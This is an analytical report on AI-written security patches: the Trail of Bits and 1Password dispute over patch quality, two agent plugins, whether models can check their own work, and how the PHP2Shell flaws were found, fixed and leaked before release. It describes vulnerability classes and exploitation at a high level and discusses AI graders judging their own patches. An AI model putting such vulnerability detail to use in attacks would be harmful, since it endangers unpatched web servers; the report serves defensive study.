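Trail of Bits published its own figures in a post of 15 September, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. By 14 September, the programme had submitted 240 public pull requests, up from the 64 that Trail of Bits counted in the first week. Agents wrote the patches, and engineers directed the work and checked the results. Maintainers had merged 126 of the pull requests and closed 60 without merging, and 54 were still open, so they had accepted 67.7% of those they had decided on.

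Trail of Bits found that maintainers had made security-relevant changes to 33 of the 126 merged pull requests, about a quarter, either to repair the fix or to make it cover more cases. An engineer had already checked these fixes. Trail of Bits found no sign of such changes in 91 others, and the remaining two were unclear.

Other work replaced 36 of the 60 closed patches, 14 ran into matters such as project policy or scope, three were duplicates and three were hard to classify. Maintainers explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds. That figure may understate the number of flawed patches, because a maintainer who receives one may write a better patch, and the original could then count as replaced.

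Trail of Bits may have classified its patch for the web server freenginx this way. The bug was a memory error in a module that runs Perl scripts. The agent's patch left one of three vulnerable paths open and could cause a new crash when the server cleaned up after a request. The maintainer closed the pull request and wrote a separate fix that covered all three paths but introduced the same crash. Trail of Bits accepts the criticism of its patch.

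A merge doesn't prove that a patch is good either. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation organisation, asked four maintainers to judge 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Acceptance evidently depends partly on who reviews a patch and when.

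Trail of Bits therefore also looked for regressions, changes that break something that used to work. It examined about 33,500 later commits (recorded changes to a project's code) to see whether any repaired damage from its patches. By October it had extended the review to every merged patch by its own engineers. It confirmed 21 regressions in just over 130 pull requests, or about one for every six pull requests. Sixteen affected what the software did, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. There may be more, because agents found different candidates each time they searched.

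The firm says none of the 21 broke a security protection. That claim is harder to accept for two examples it gave in September. In the Go library go-jose, a patch for a crash exposed an older gap in the checks, so the library could accept an encrypted message whose key had the wrong length for the stated algorithm. In noble-curves, a JavaScript cryptography library, a patch allowed altered data in a repeated request to bypass a check. Both libraries now have fixes, and Trail of Bits found neither flaw exploitable. But the tracker has a medium-severity entry for go-jose that appears to describe the same gap. If so, the programme's list of bugs found includes one that its own patch exposed.

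People get fixes wrong too. When Trail of Bits audits a client's software, it later checks whether the client's fixes work. Across 236 audits from 2024 to 2026, the developers' first fix failed to fully resolve 283 of 2,265 vulnerabilities (12.5%), even though they knew their own code, had a detailed report and expected a review. The true failure rate may be higher, because the firm sometimes points out a mistake informally before the formal check.

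That 12.5% isn't directly comparable with the 33 revised patches, so the two figures don't show that agents are twice as bad. Some of the 33 revisions extended a fix that already worked, and the bugs were different. Trail of Bits says a fair comparison would need the same tasks and working conditions. Its data do show that the baseline for judging AI patches is well short of perfect.

### The dispute with 1Password

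The September post was a reply to a much more pessimistic study. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities, including flaws in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Fixing each one required changes in several places. For each flaw and model, the researchers combined three working environments with nine prompts and ran each combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

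| Outcome | Share of the remaining 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and broke nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

1Password had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. The rate was 31% when the prompt contained only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong. Over a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the input, but the correct fix was to replace the component that evaluated the input with a restricted one.

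CyberScoop reported the result under the headline *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, which leaves out how the researchers chose the bugs.

Trail of Bits argued that the 26% figure is a misleading guide to ordinary patching. It had a stake because it was OpenAI's partner and 1Password's paper used the freenginx patch as a case study, but several of its objections are strong. 1Password chose the six flaws for their difficulty, and the clean-fix rate ranged from 3% to 60% among them, so a different six could have produced a very different average. Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix. In more than a third of the trials, the agent couldn't build or run the code, which is an odd way to work when testing is possible. Agents with a proof of concept were also told to stop once the patch defeated it, but the grading covered other paths to the same flaw.

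Trail of Bits reanalysed the trials in which agents could run code and were not told to apply the wrong fix, and found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack 1Password had supplied. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because all four patches in the shop example would also count as successes. Trail of Bits acknowledges that a patch can block one attack without being a complete repair, but it doesn't say how many of the 3,067 were complete.

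The bad prompts explain less of the low score than the criticism suggests. 1Password's clean-fix rate was only 31% even when all the guidance was correct. The ban on testing may have mattered more, and the difficulty of the bugs probably mattered most, which is a reason to apply the result only to difficult bugs.

The grading is a weakness. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and their verdicts matched those of human reviewers in only 65.9% of the cases that people checked. They agreed with people more often on whether the original bug was gone (87.7%) than on whether the patch had added a new one (70.5%). The two models also disagreed with each other on 36.8% of the patches.

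Some of these errors made the models look worse. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on one flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ penalised a change that a correct fix was supposed to make. Other errors made the models look better. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, draws attention to a mistake in the official Linux fix that the graders used as their reference. The paper reports 248 AI patches with the same mistake, only 24 of which the graders had caught. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to roughly 8%. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that had only moved the flaw. Correcting these two errors would lower the 26%, so they don't support the claim that 1Password was too pessimistic.

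In an update to its page on 26 October, 1Password said it had modelled plausible constraints on developers, such as default settings and limited budgets, and acknowledged feedback that these may have limited the agents' performance. It has released all 6,480 patches so that others can regrade them. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 often failed on hard repairs, but weak evidence of how often they fail in general.

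### Two plugins for writing and checking patches

Trail of Bits released two plugins on 21 October in response to regressions it had introduced. The plugins are packages of instructions and tools for coding agents, and they draw on the company's review of merged patches and on thousands of its engineers' Codex sessions. It published them with a post titled *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?*

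The first, patching-bugs, takes a bug report, reproduces the bug, writes a fix and tests it. It runs the same demonstration of the bug three times. The original code must fail, the patched code must pass, and the code must fail again once the agent has removed the patch. The third run helps rule out the possibility that the bug disappeared because something else in the test setup changed. The plugin also directs the agent to restore the rule that the bug violated. In the shop example, that rule would be that no quantity may be negative, which would lead to a fix in both functions.

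The second, regression-hunt, looks for damage from a patch:

1. An agent traces the changed code to the parts of the program that depend on it and lists what might have broken.
2. It tries to demonstrate each problem on a running copy of the software, using it as a real user would.
3. A new agent, which has not seen the earlier work, repeats the demonstration.
4. Another step judges whether the evidence meets a written definition of a regression. It rejects, for example, bugs that existed before the patch.

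Trail of Bits compared regression-hunt with plain Codex, given the prompt "review the PR for regressions", on the 21 known regressions. The plugin produced 25% fewer false positives (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%), but it classed some of the known regressions as borderline because it could not gather enough evidence to confirm them. That may be a good trade for a maintainer with too many reports, but for one about to release the patch, a missed regression could be worse than a false alarm.

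The test may also overstate the plugin's performance, because its designers had studied the same set of patches. Trail of Bits has not yet published an evaluation of patching-bugs, so it is unclear whether it produces better fixes than an engineer using Codex without it.

Both plugins work best if the project supplies its threat model and a PATCHING_GUIDELINES.md file that explains how its maintainers want fixes written. The guidelines help because maintainers may reject even a correct patch if it is too large or in the wrong place. For the multimedia software GPAC, Trail of Bits' engineers wrote the threat model and patching instructions themselves.

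### Can a model check its own work?

In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's models search for bugs, help filter the results and write most of the patches, so a misunderstanding at the start can carry through to the end. If a model wrongly concludes that the shop's bug is only in add_item, it may write a patch for that function and a test that calls nothing else. The test will pass, and a second copy of the model may accept the same explanation.

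OpenAI responds that people are involved throughout, from checking the findings to developing the patches. This is a good answer to the charge that a model approves its own work, because maintainers have the final say, but it is less convincing on the worry about shared mistakes. In the 33 security revisions, maintainers caught things that the engineers had missed or left out, but neither group caught the 21 regressions.

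Running the code helps, since a crash doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Anthropic made a similar recommendation to 1Password, that teams verify patches by running them and keep experts as the final reviewers. But someone still has to choose what to run. The three-run demonstration in patching-bugs would pass all four shop patches if it only tested adding −1 books.

Another option is to bring in a different model. Team Atlanta gave one agent several patches for the same bug, all of which had passed the automatic tests, and asked it to choose the best. Its choices matched or beat the results of every individual agent, and choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. The selector ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, which had also written some of the candidates. So a model can judge patches usefully even when its own are among them, at least if it has alternatives to compare,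 since a patch that repairs the cause tends to stand out beside one that only hides the crash.

For a separate audit of a code library for the blockchain system Miden, Trail of Bits built its analysis tools with both Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and had the agents switch between writing code and reviewing it. The Rust pipeline in Patch the Planet also used a different model as its second judge, but regression-hunt's published design requires only a fresh agent, which could use the same model. Adding a competitor's model to every patch review would be a fairly cheap precaution, though it might be awkward in a programme that OpenAI pays for.

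It would not make the checks fully independent. The freenginx maintainer and the agent worked separately and still introduced the same crash, because the code made that mistake easy. The two sides of the benchmark dispute at least agree on the need for expert review. 1Password's paper, as quoted by the security training organisation SANS, concluded that AI patches "still require review from a skilled engineer with domain expertise". For many of the 1,376 issues without a patch, the maintainer is the person best qualified to do that review.

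## PHP: how two critical flaws were found and why the fix took two months

Probably the most serious flaw that Patch the Planet has helped uncover came from a problem that PHP's developers had known about since 2024. They had considered several fixes but could not settle on one. In August 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could use the problem to run code on web servers. The developers then made it their top priority, and on 21 October they released fixes for it and a related flaw.

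### A language behind most websites

PHP is an open-source programming language for websites. When a visitor requests a page, PHP runs the site's code on the server and sends back the result. WordPress, a very popular system for building websites, runs on PHP. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70% of all websites use PHP. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running it. One address can serve many websites, so the number of sites is probably much larger.

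PHP has few maintainers. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays developers to work on the language, has a core team of 13 people in eight countries, most of them part-time, according to its *Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Others contribute too, but few know the engine, the part of PHP that runs programs, well enough to change how it manages memory.

### What the flaws allowed

A web server keeps several PHP workers running. Each worker handles one request after another, and has to clear away what one request left behind before it starts the next. Both flaws could appear when something forced a worker to stop partway through. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes them like this:

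- **The out-of-memory flaw (CVE-2026-109618).** PHP limits how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as valid, which corrupted memory.
- **The stale-state flaw (CVE-2026-109619).** A fatal error at the wrong point could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request. A later request in the same worker could then use that memory, although PHP had already released it.

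The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could each let someone without an account on a site run code on its server. The PHP team rated the severity of each at 9.2 out of 10, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026), but researchers demonstrated a broader attack with the out-of-memory flaw. On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server through a module called mod_php, they exploited it with default settings before any of the site's own code ran, so writing the site carefully gave no protection. On PHP-FPM, which runs PHP separately from the web server, they had to reach the flaw through an application's code. For the stale-state flaw, its reporter demonstrated an attack on one real application running on mod_php.

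On the day of the release, Barnes (2026) reported in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the flaws affected every PHP installation that serves web requests. According to the PHP team, Barnes reported, only updating would fully protect a server.

### Early signs, from 2004 to the 2024 audit

Attackers had exploited PHP's memory limit before. Calif's *php2shell* traces this kind of attack to 2004, when Stefan Esser, who now works with Calif, found the first such flaw that could be exploited remotely. He thought his exploit was too dangerous to publish. CORE and Immunity, two companies that sold exploits, later developed their own and did not publish them either. In 2020 someone reported that certain long variables could make PHP run out of memory and fail to clean up temporary files, but nobody considered this important at the time.

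PHP then had its first external security audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German state-backed funder of open-source software, commissioned it. The nonprofit OSTIF organised it, and the French security company Quarkslab did the work. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists eight people on PHP's side and five at Quarkslab. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the audit took almost two months and found 27 vulnerabilities, but that Quarkslab assessed the code positively overall.

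Calif says OSTIF and Quarkslab rediscovered the out-of-memory problem during the audit, but the PHP Foundation says one of its own contractors saw the first signs while fixing a different issue that Quarkslab had reported. The Foundation's account is probably better, because it is more specific and the Foundation would know what its contractor was working on. In both accounts, people found the underlying problem two years before GPT-5.6 Sol was involved.

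### Why the problem stalled

In 2024 the developers suspected the problem might be exploitable, but they found no concrete way to exploit it. The audit had also found other bugs whose effects were clear, and the developers prioritized those.

By the Foundation's account, PHP's security team developed several competing repairs, and work on them stalled and restarted over months. Greig's statement that PHP's officials took no action in 2024 is therefore too harsh. Each repair would have broken existing PHP code, created new ways to knock a server offline, or required changes to many third-party extensions. Extensions are add-ons that work directly with the engine, and the team thought it impossible to coordinate the many people who write them.

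PHP could prevent half-prepared data by waiting for a safe moment to stop a request that had reached its memory limit. But the request would keep using memory in the meantime, and an attacker might use the delay to exhaust the server. If PHP instead changed the rules for how extensions handle an interruption, every extension that relied on the old rules would need an update.

The security team also decided by consensus, which made it hard to accept any drawback. Suppose five developers are choosing among the three kinds of repair. Two cannot accept breaking old code, two others cannot accept a new way to knock servers offline, and the fifth cannot accept asking extension authors for changes. All three repairs fail if everyone has to agree, but any of them could pass by majority vote, and the one that affects extensions would have four votes out of five.

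Few people could resolve the technical disagreement, and those who knew the engine had many other duties. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the decision process and a lack of resources. It says the security team has started moving towards majority decisions, and that the Foundation's leadership would now hear much sooner if a difficult trade-off were holding up the fix for a serious flaw.

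Still, the team's caution was reasonable given what it knew. A bad change to the engine could have broken many websites, and the benefit of the repair was uncertain because nobody had shown that an attack was possible. The mistake was leaving the question open for so long.

### The discovery in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, several AI models had already searched PHP for bugs. The Foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, to scan the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Calif had published its own PHP research earlier in the year. It had looked for remaining bugs from another well-known family and found nothing that an attacker could exploit by default. Calif did not expect to find anything critical this time either.

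| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit of PHP within Patch the Planet |
| 1 August | Calif finds the first pieces of an attack |
| 11 August | Calif reports the out-of-memory flaw to PHP; OpenAI reports the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |

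Calif's researchers made progress by asking questions based on Esser's earlier findings. This resembles the variant analysis that Trail of Bits used on the Rust compiler, except that it started from 22-year-old findings that a colleague remembered. Their first result was an attack on WordPress. They kept looking for better results and found two more, which led to reliable attacks on mod_php and PHP-FPM. This search probably took up most of the ten days between the discovery and the report.

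The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that "stumped human developers" and became working exploits in two weeks. The timing is about right, since Calif reported 12 days after it started. "Stumped" is only half right, because although PHP's developers had failed to find an attack, they had more trouble choosing a fix, which the model did not do for them.

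According to Constantin, Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Its results support this view, since other teams had used capable models to search the same code without reporting this attack. Calif's choice of question therefore probably made much of the difference. The size of the effect is unknown because Calif did not publish a comparison in which the same model searched without Esser's history.

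### Who found which flaw

The four organisations closest to the discovery agree on the outline but credit it differently.

OpenAI says that Calif identified "a critical flaw" using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz independently discovered and reported both flaws. The PHP Foundation says Ryan A of Calif reported the out-of-memory flaw on 11 August, and that OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Calif's introduction credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with discovering the two flaws, and PHP's advisory also credits researchers from all three. Wiz said it found the flaws independently, weeks after Calif. It used its own tool, Wiz Atlas, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

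The Foundation received the reports, so its dates are the best evidence of who told PHP what and when. According to those dates, Calif and OpenAI were the first to report the out-of-memory flaw. It is less clear who first reported the stale-state flaw. OpenAI credits Calif with one flaw and Wiz with both, which suggests Wiz did, but OpenAI may have reported that flaw too.

Some press accounts blur these differences. Greig writes that Calif reported "the bugs" on 11 August, but the Foundation's account of that day mentions only the out-of-memory problem. Krazit says OpenAI and Wiz later "verified" Calif's find, which makes it sound as if they were checking Calif's report. If OpenAI and Wiz worked independently, as the Foundation and OpenAI say, their reports are much stronger evidence that the flaw had become easy to find.

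It is somewhat harder to tell whether OpenAI worked independently than whether Wiz did, because OpenAI was paying for Calif's audit and both reported the same root cause on the same day. The timing may be a coincidence, or the OpenAI and Calif teams may have known about each other's progress. The Foundation does not explain it.

Trail of Bits seems to have played a small part at this stage. Greig lists it among the companies that found the same vulnerabilities, but the Foundation says only that it has been auditing PHP "more recently" and does not include it among those whose reports revealed the problem's full impact. Since PHP's advisory does not credit the firm either, the discovery is better attributed to Patch the Planet's other security partner.

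The Foundation and Calif give slightly different accounts of how PHP joined the programme. The Foundation says it got PHP in. Calif says that OpenAI had invited Calif to take part, that PHP stood out as a target, and that Esser put the firm in touch with Volker Dusch of the Foundation, who accepted Calif's invitation. Both accounts can be true, because Dusch was acting for the Foundation.

### What a working attack changed

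Calif's demonstration removed the main argument for waiting, which was that the repairs would certainly cause problems while the danger might not exist. The developers now knew that leaving the flaw open would let strangers run code on a large share of the world's web servers, so a repair that broke some extensions looked like the lesser harm.

A working attack also gives developers a way to test a fix, which they didn't have in 2024. A patch that stops one demonstrated attack may leave other routes open, as in the online-shop example, so the further attacks that Wiz reported in August and OpenAI reported in September were also useful.

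From 11 August the out-of-memory problem was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full time, and eventually through weekends and around the clock.

### Who made the fix, and who paid

PHP's maintainers led the repair and the release. OpenAI agrees, although it also says it "led a coalition" over the two months. The Foundation's staff were also coordinating with the other parties, so OpenAI probably led only part of the coordination.

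OpenAI still contributed substantially. It funded the audit that produced Calif's report, itself found the root cause and further attacks, and supplied Daybreak Red, which the Foundation uses to check reports and exploits. OpenAI, Wiz and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also provided research and technical support, and prepared protections that could be in place when the flaws became public. These could reduce, but not remove, the danger to sites that had not yet updated.

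The PHP Foundation says AI helps its security team check reports and group those with the same root cause, while a person makes every decision and works on every patch. In much of Patch the Planet, by contrast, agents write the patches and engineers check them. PHP's approach makes sense for its engine, because the hard part was deciding which users should bear the drawbacks of a fix.

Most of the people available for this work had joined the Foundation's security effort only recently:

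- In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced an Ecosystem Security Team, funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega. Dusch leads it. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* describes the job as a six-month, full-time role.
- Alexandre Daubois joined the Foundation in July to help sort and fix security reports.
- Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make PHP's code harder to attack. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, traces the team's funding to the same Alpha-Omega grant.

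The team's original job covered more than the PHP engine. In its first month, Dusch was asking PHP users what they needed, recruiting volunteers and using the grant to scan other projects in the PHP ecosystem, according to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026). Reports about PHP itself also kept arriving during the repair. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

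The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the problem full time. That seems right, given how little the part-time arrangement had achieved since 2024. But the funding is not secure. A six-month role that began in May would end in November unless somebody extended it, and the Foundation used its release-day post to ask organisations that depend on PHP for more support. Staffing was thin even at the end. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that Scherzer published the release's code changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, because leaks had forced the team to release a day early.

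### Was two months too long?

PHP released the fix 71 days after Calif's report. That is longer than CERT/CC's usual 45-day limit but within Google's 90. zlib's maintainers took about four months to release fixes for less dangerous flaws. Ten weeks is fairly quick for a change to memory management and error handling in four supported versions of PHP, but the two years before Calif's report are much harder to defend.

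More time might also have produced a better repair. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, including an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. The October release had not fully repaired PHP2Shell, even though several expert teams had working attacks to test against. This supports the concern developers had in 2024 about shipping the wrong repair.

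The fix also reaches only part of the web. PHP's developers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5 and no longer update older ones. Greig reports that at least 758,000 of the addresses in VirusTotal's count, or about 15%, were running those older versions. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. The two figures are far apart, but they don't necessarily conflict because VirusTotal's is a minimum.

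### Did AI find the flaws before attackers did?

According to Constantin, OpenAI presents the PHP case as proof that AI can find flaws this serious before criminals do. OpenAI calls the period in which defenders are ahead a "Defender's Window".

The public evidence supports the claim that defenders found a working attack first. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that security companies saw attempts to exploit both flaws before the patches came out. But details had been circulating online since at least the day before the release, which is a more likely explanation for the attempts than an attacker who had known about the flaws for months. The Foundation looked into several supposed exploits shared on 20 October and found none that worked.

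The evidence supports only "before any known attack", because an earlier, quieter attacker is difficult to rule out. The exploits that CORE and Immunity wrote after Esser's 2004 discovery show that skilled people can keep an attack on PHP's memory limit to themselves. Somebody could have done the same with this one, and a few careful attacks might have looked like ordinary crashes.

AI made a large contribution, but a narrower one than finding the flaw. One of PHP's own developers found the first signs of the out-of-memory problem, and Calif's researchers knew from Esser's work where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol helped the researchers turn a suspicion into a working attack within days, which people had not managed in 2024.

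The lead over attackers was probably small too. Wiz reported its attacks 13 days after Calif, and Calif said it had used only generally available models. Calif may have had fewer requests refused than an ordinary customer would, because it was working for an OpenAI programme. But Esser's 2004 research was public, so an attacker could also have started from it. PHP's developers then needed ten weeks to prepare a fix, and the defenders would keep their lead during that time only if nobody else had the same idea.

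## PHP: how the secrecy broke down, and the plan that followed

PHP2Shell stayed secret for ten weeks after Calif reported it, but the secrecy broke down in the last few days before the planned release. PHP's developers had planned to release the fixes on Thursday 22 October 2026, at 11 a.m. US Eastern time, but did so about 25 hours early, after other people had published the CVE numbers, a video of an attack and then the fix itself. On the day of the early release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for handling such flaws in future.

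### The days before the release

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells the software company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 19–20 October | Rumours spread online |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
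| 21 October, about 13:40 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 22 October, 15:00 | Planned release |

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks on 20 October. Someone posted anonymously on the forum Hacker News, citing a reliable source. The post came down, but screenshots had already reached X and Mastodon. A screenshot of an attack tool credited to Calif also got out. Then the security company watchTowr confirmed the flaws and posted both CVE numbers, while noting that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET".

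Calif, which had found the out-of-memory flaw, also caused one of the leaks. According to Greig, the PHP Foundation said that Calif "mistakenly published a video" of its attack working against several targets. The video revealed further details, and copies kept circulating after the original was gone. The Foundation said this sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

Many of those attempts were poor. Volker Dusch, from the Foundation's Ecosystem Security Team, said he had checked several that people were showing off on social media, and that they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). He contrasted their makers with researchers who use AI but still think for themselves, which suggests that some had asked a model to rebuild the attack and believed the result.

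The rumours also misled website operators. Daubois says they were right that the flaws were serious but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people protect themselves. People spreading the rumours gave the severity as 10.0 instead of 9.2 and repeatedly recommended one PHP setting as the fix, without mentioning the stopgap that actually helped. For almost 23 hours after the CVE numbers appeared, operators knew something was badly wrong but had no official fix.

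PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, but the Foundation argued that they could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. This is a good reason, because the PHP project publishes source code, while most users get PHP from a Linux distribution such as Debian or Red Hat, or as an image (a ready-to-run package containing a program and everything it needs). An immediate release would have shown attackers the fix before most users could install it.

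### Why Chainguard released early

Chainguard, which distributes such images and had received the patch in advance, published images containing the fix about six hours before PHP's release. The Foundation says "more than six hours", apparently counting back from the scheduled release time of 14:00 UTC, which The Hacker News also gives. But EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the release time as 13:40, citing a joint statement by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA. The earlier time is probably right, since WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), which urged site owners to update, went up at 13:44.

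Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment, but its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision on LinkedIn. Barnes (2026) summarises his account in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same issue itself, using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes.

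Lorenc gave three reasons for releasing early: Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much was already public, and other security companies had confirmed attacks. He said the disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that anyone could use the new images, not just Chainguard's customers. He also apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress.

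Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member who says he wrote its statement, disputes the third reason. He said the companies had reported people probing servers and trying to exploit the flaws, but no confirmed success. He also said Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, but Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately. Both accounts could be true if the notice went to other members of the group, but neither man says exactly who received it.

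Lorenc's first reason is stronger than his third. If a basic prompt could find the flaw, attackers who had seen the rumours might find it too. But Chainguard already knew there was something to find and had experts who could recognise it. Lorenc was also defending his own decision, so he had a reason to stress how easy the search was.

Even if he was right about the danger, his response helped relatively few people. Someone running PHP from Debian could not easily switch to Chainguard's images overnight, but an attacker anywhere could compare the new images with the old ones to find what had changed. Barnes called the early release a bad decision, partly because somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first probe would end almost immediately. He seems right, given that the official release was only hours away and the other distributors were still waiting for it.

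Broadcom (2026), which also distributes PHP, held its images until the official release and published the first less than an hour later. It called embargoes imperfect but the most effective mechanism available. Broadcom was advertising its own images, so it had an interest in the comparison with Chainguard. Its example still shows that a distributor could prepare its images fully and wait for the official release.

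### Sites offline and attempted attacks

On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig, who links to a post by the Dutch public works agency Rijkswaterstaat. Krazit adds that many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out. This was sensible for a site that could go a day without visitors, because the danger was known and there was no fix yet, but most of the downtime would have been unnecessary if the secret had been kept. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also published an alert on 21 October calling for immediate patching.

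Cloudflare reported attempted attacks on the morning of 21 October. As of 19:00 UTC that day, the available reports had not confirmed any compromises, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). A month later, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited" but gave no figures. There seems to be no public count of confirmed break-ins, so the total damage is unknown.

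InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. That was 17 October, two or three days before the rumours spread, which doesn't fit the idea that attackers learned of the flaws from the public leaks. The attempt could have been a test by somebody in the disclosure group, an attack by somebody who had heard privately, or the work of somebody who had found the flaws independently. It gives Lorenc's worry some support, although an attempt is not a successful attack. It also slightly weakens OpenAI's claim that defenders got there first.

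The number of exposed systems is also uncertain. VirusTotal did not confirm that the 5.1 million addresses in its count were vulnerable. Only 85,000 of them, less than 2%, were running the newest releases available before 21 October. That figure probably understates how many users keep PHP up to date, since many servers hide their exact version and some distributions add security fixes without changing the version number. But it is consistent with Cisco Talos' estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

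### Which old versions got a fix

Accounts differ because some describe only the PHP project's own fixes, which cover versions 8.2 to 8.5. Dusch told Barnes that the PHP team also helped coordinate backports (fixes adapted for older versions) because the flaws were so severe. The backports reached users through other organisations.

The hosting company Upsun, for example, patched the supported PHP versions first and said that 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 would follow (*Critical PHP security patches*, 2026). In the meantime, it used protections at the edge of its network. Customers on those versions didn't have to do anything.

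A site on PHP 7.4 could get a fix if its host or distributor supplied one, but not from PHP itself. It is unclear how many other hosts supplied fixes, or whether anyone patched versions older than 7.4. People who run an old version on their own server are the least likely to have read an advisory, and they have to find a trustworthy backport or upgrade, and upgrading can break their site's code.

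On 23 October, after the release, PHP published an advisory about another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, in a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. It recommended switching the feature off until the next regular release. Operators who had followed all the advice of two days earlier had already done this. Dusch called the flaw minor in comparison, because an attack requires very particular conditions. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that PHP was about to fix it. By then the flaw had been public for almost four weeks, and the only protection had been to change a setting.

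### Why more preparation means more leaks

A vendor that writes firewall rules has to know roughly what an attack looks like, and a distributor needs the patch itself. Leaving them out makes a leak less likely, but their users are then unprotected when the flaw becomes public. Adermann said close to 100 vendors were working under the PHP embargo.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people involved. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking before the release, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten companies (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>) and about 63% with 100. To bring it back to 10% with 100 companies, each company's chance of leaking would have to fall to about 0.1%. These figures are invented, and real leaks aren't independent, because one rumour can prompt several people to speak. For example, after the CVE numbers appeared, watchTowr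 may have thought there was little left to protect.

The timing of a leak matters as much as its probability. If Calif's video had appeared in August, PHP might have had to choose between a rushed repair and weeks of exposure. It appeared in October, when the fix was finished and many distributors were nearly ready, so PHP lost less than a day. This is a good reason to tell most companies as late as possible while leaving them enough time to build and test. Within two hours of the release, Broadcom decided to issue an emergency fix for one of its products, but building and testing it took much longer.

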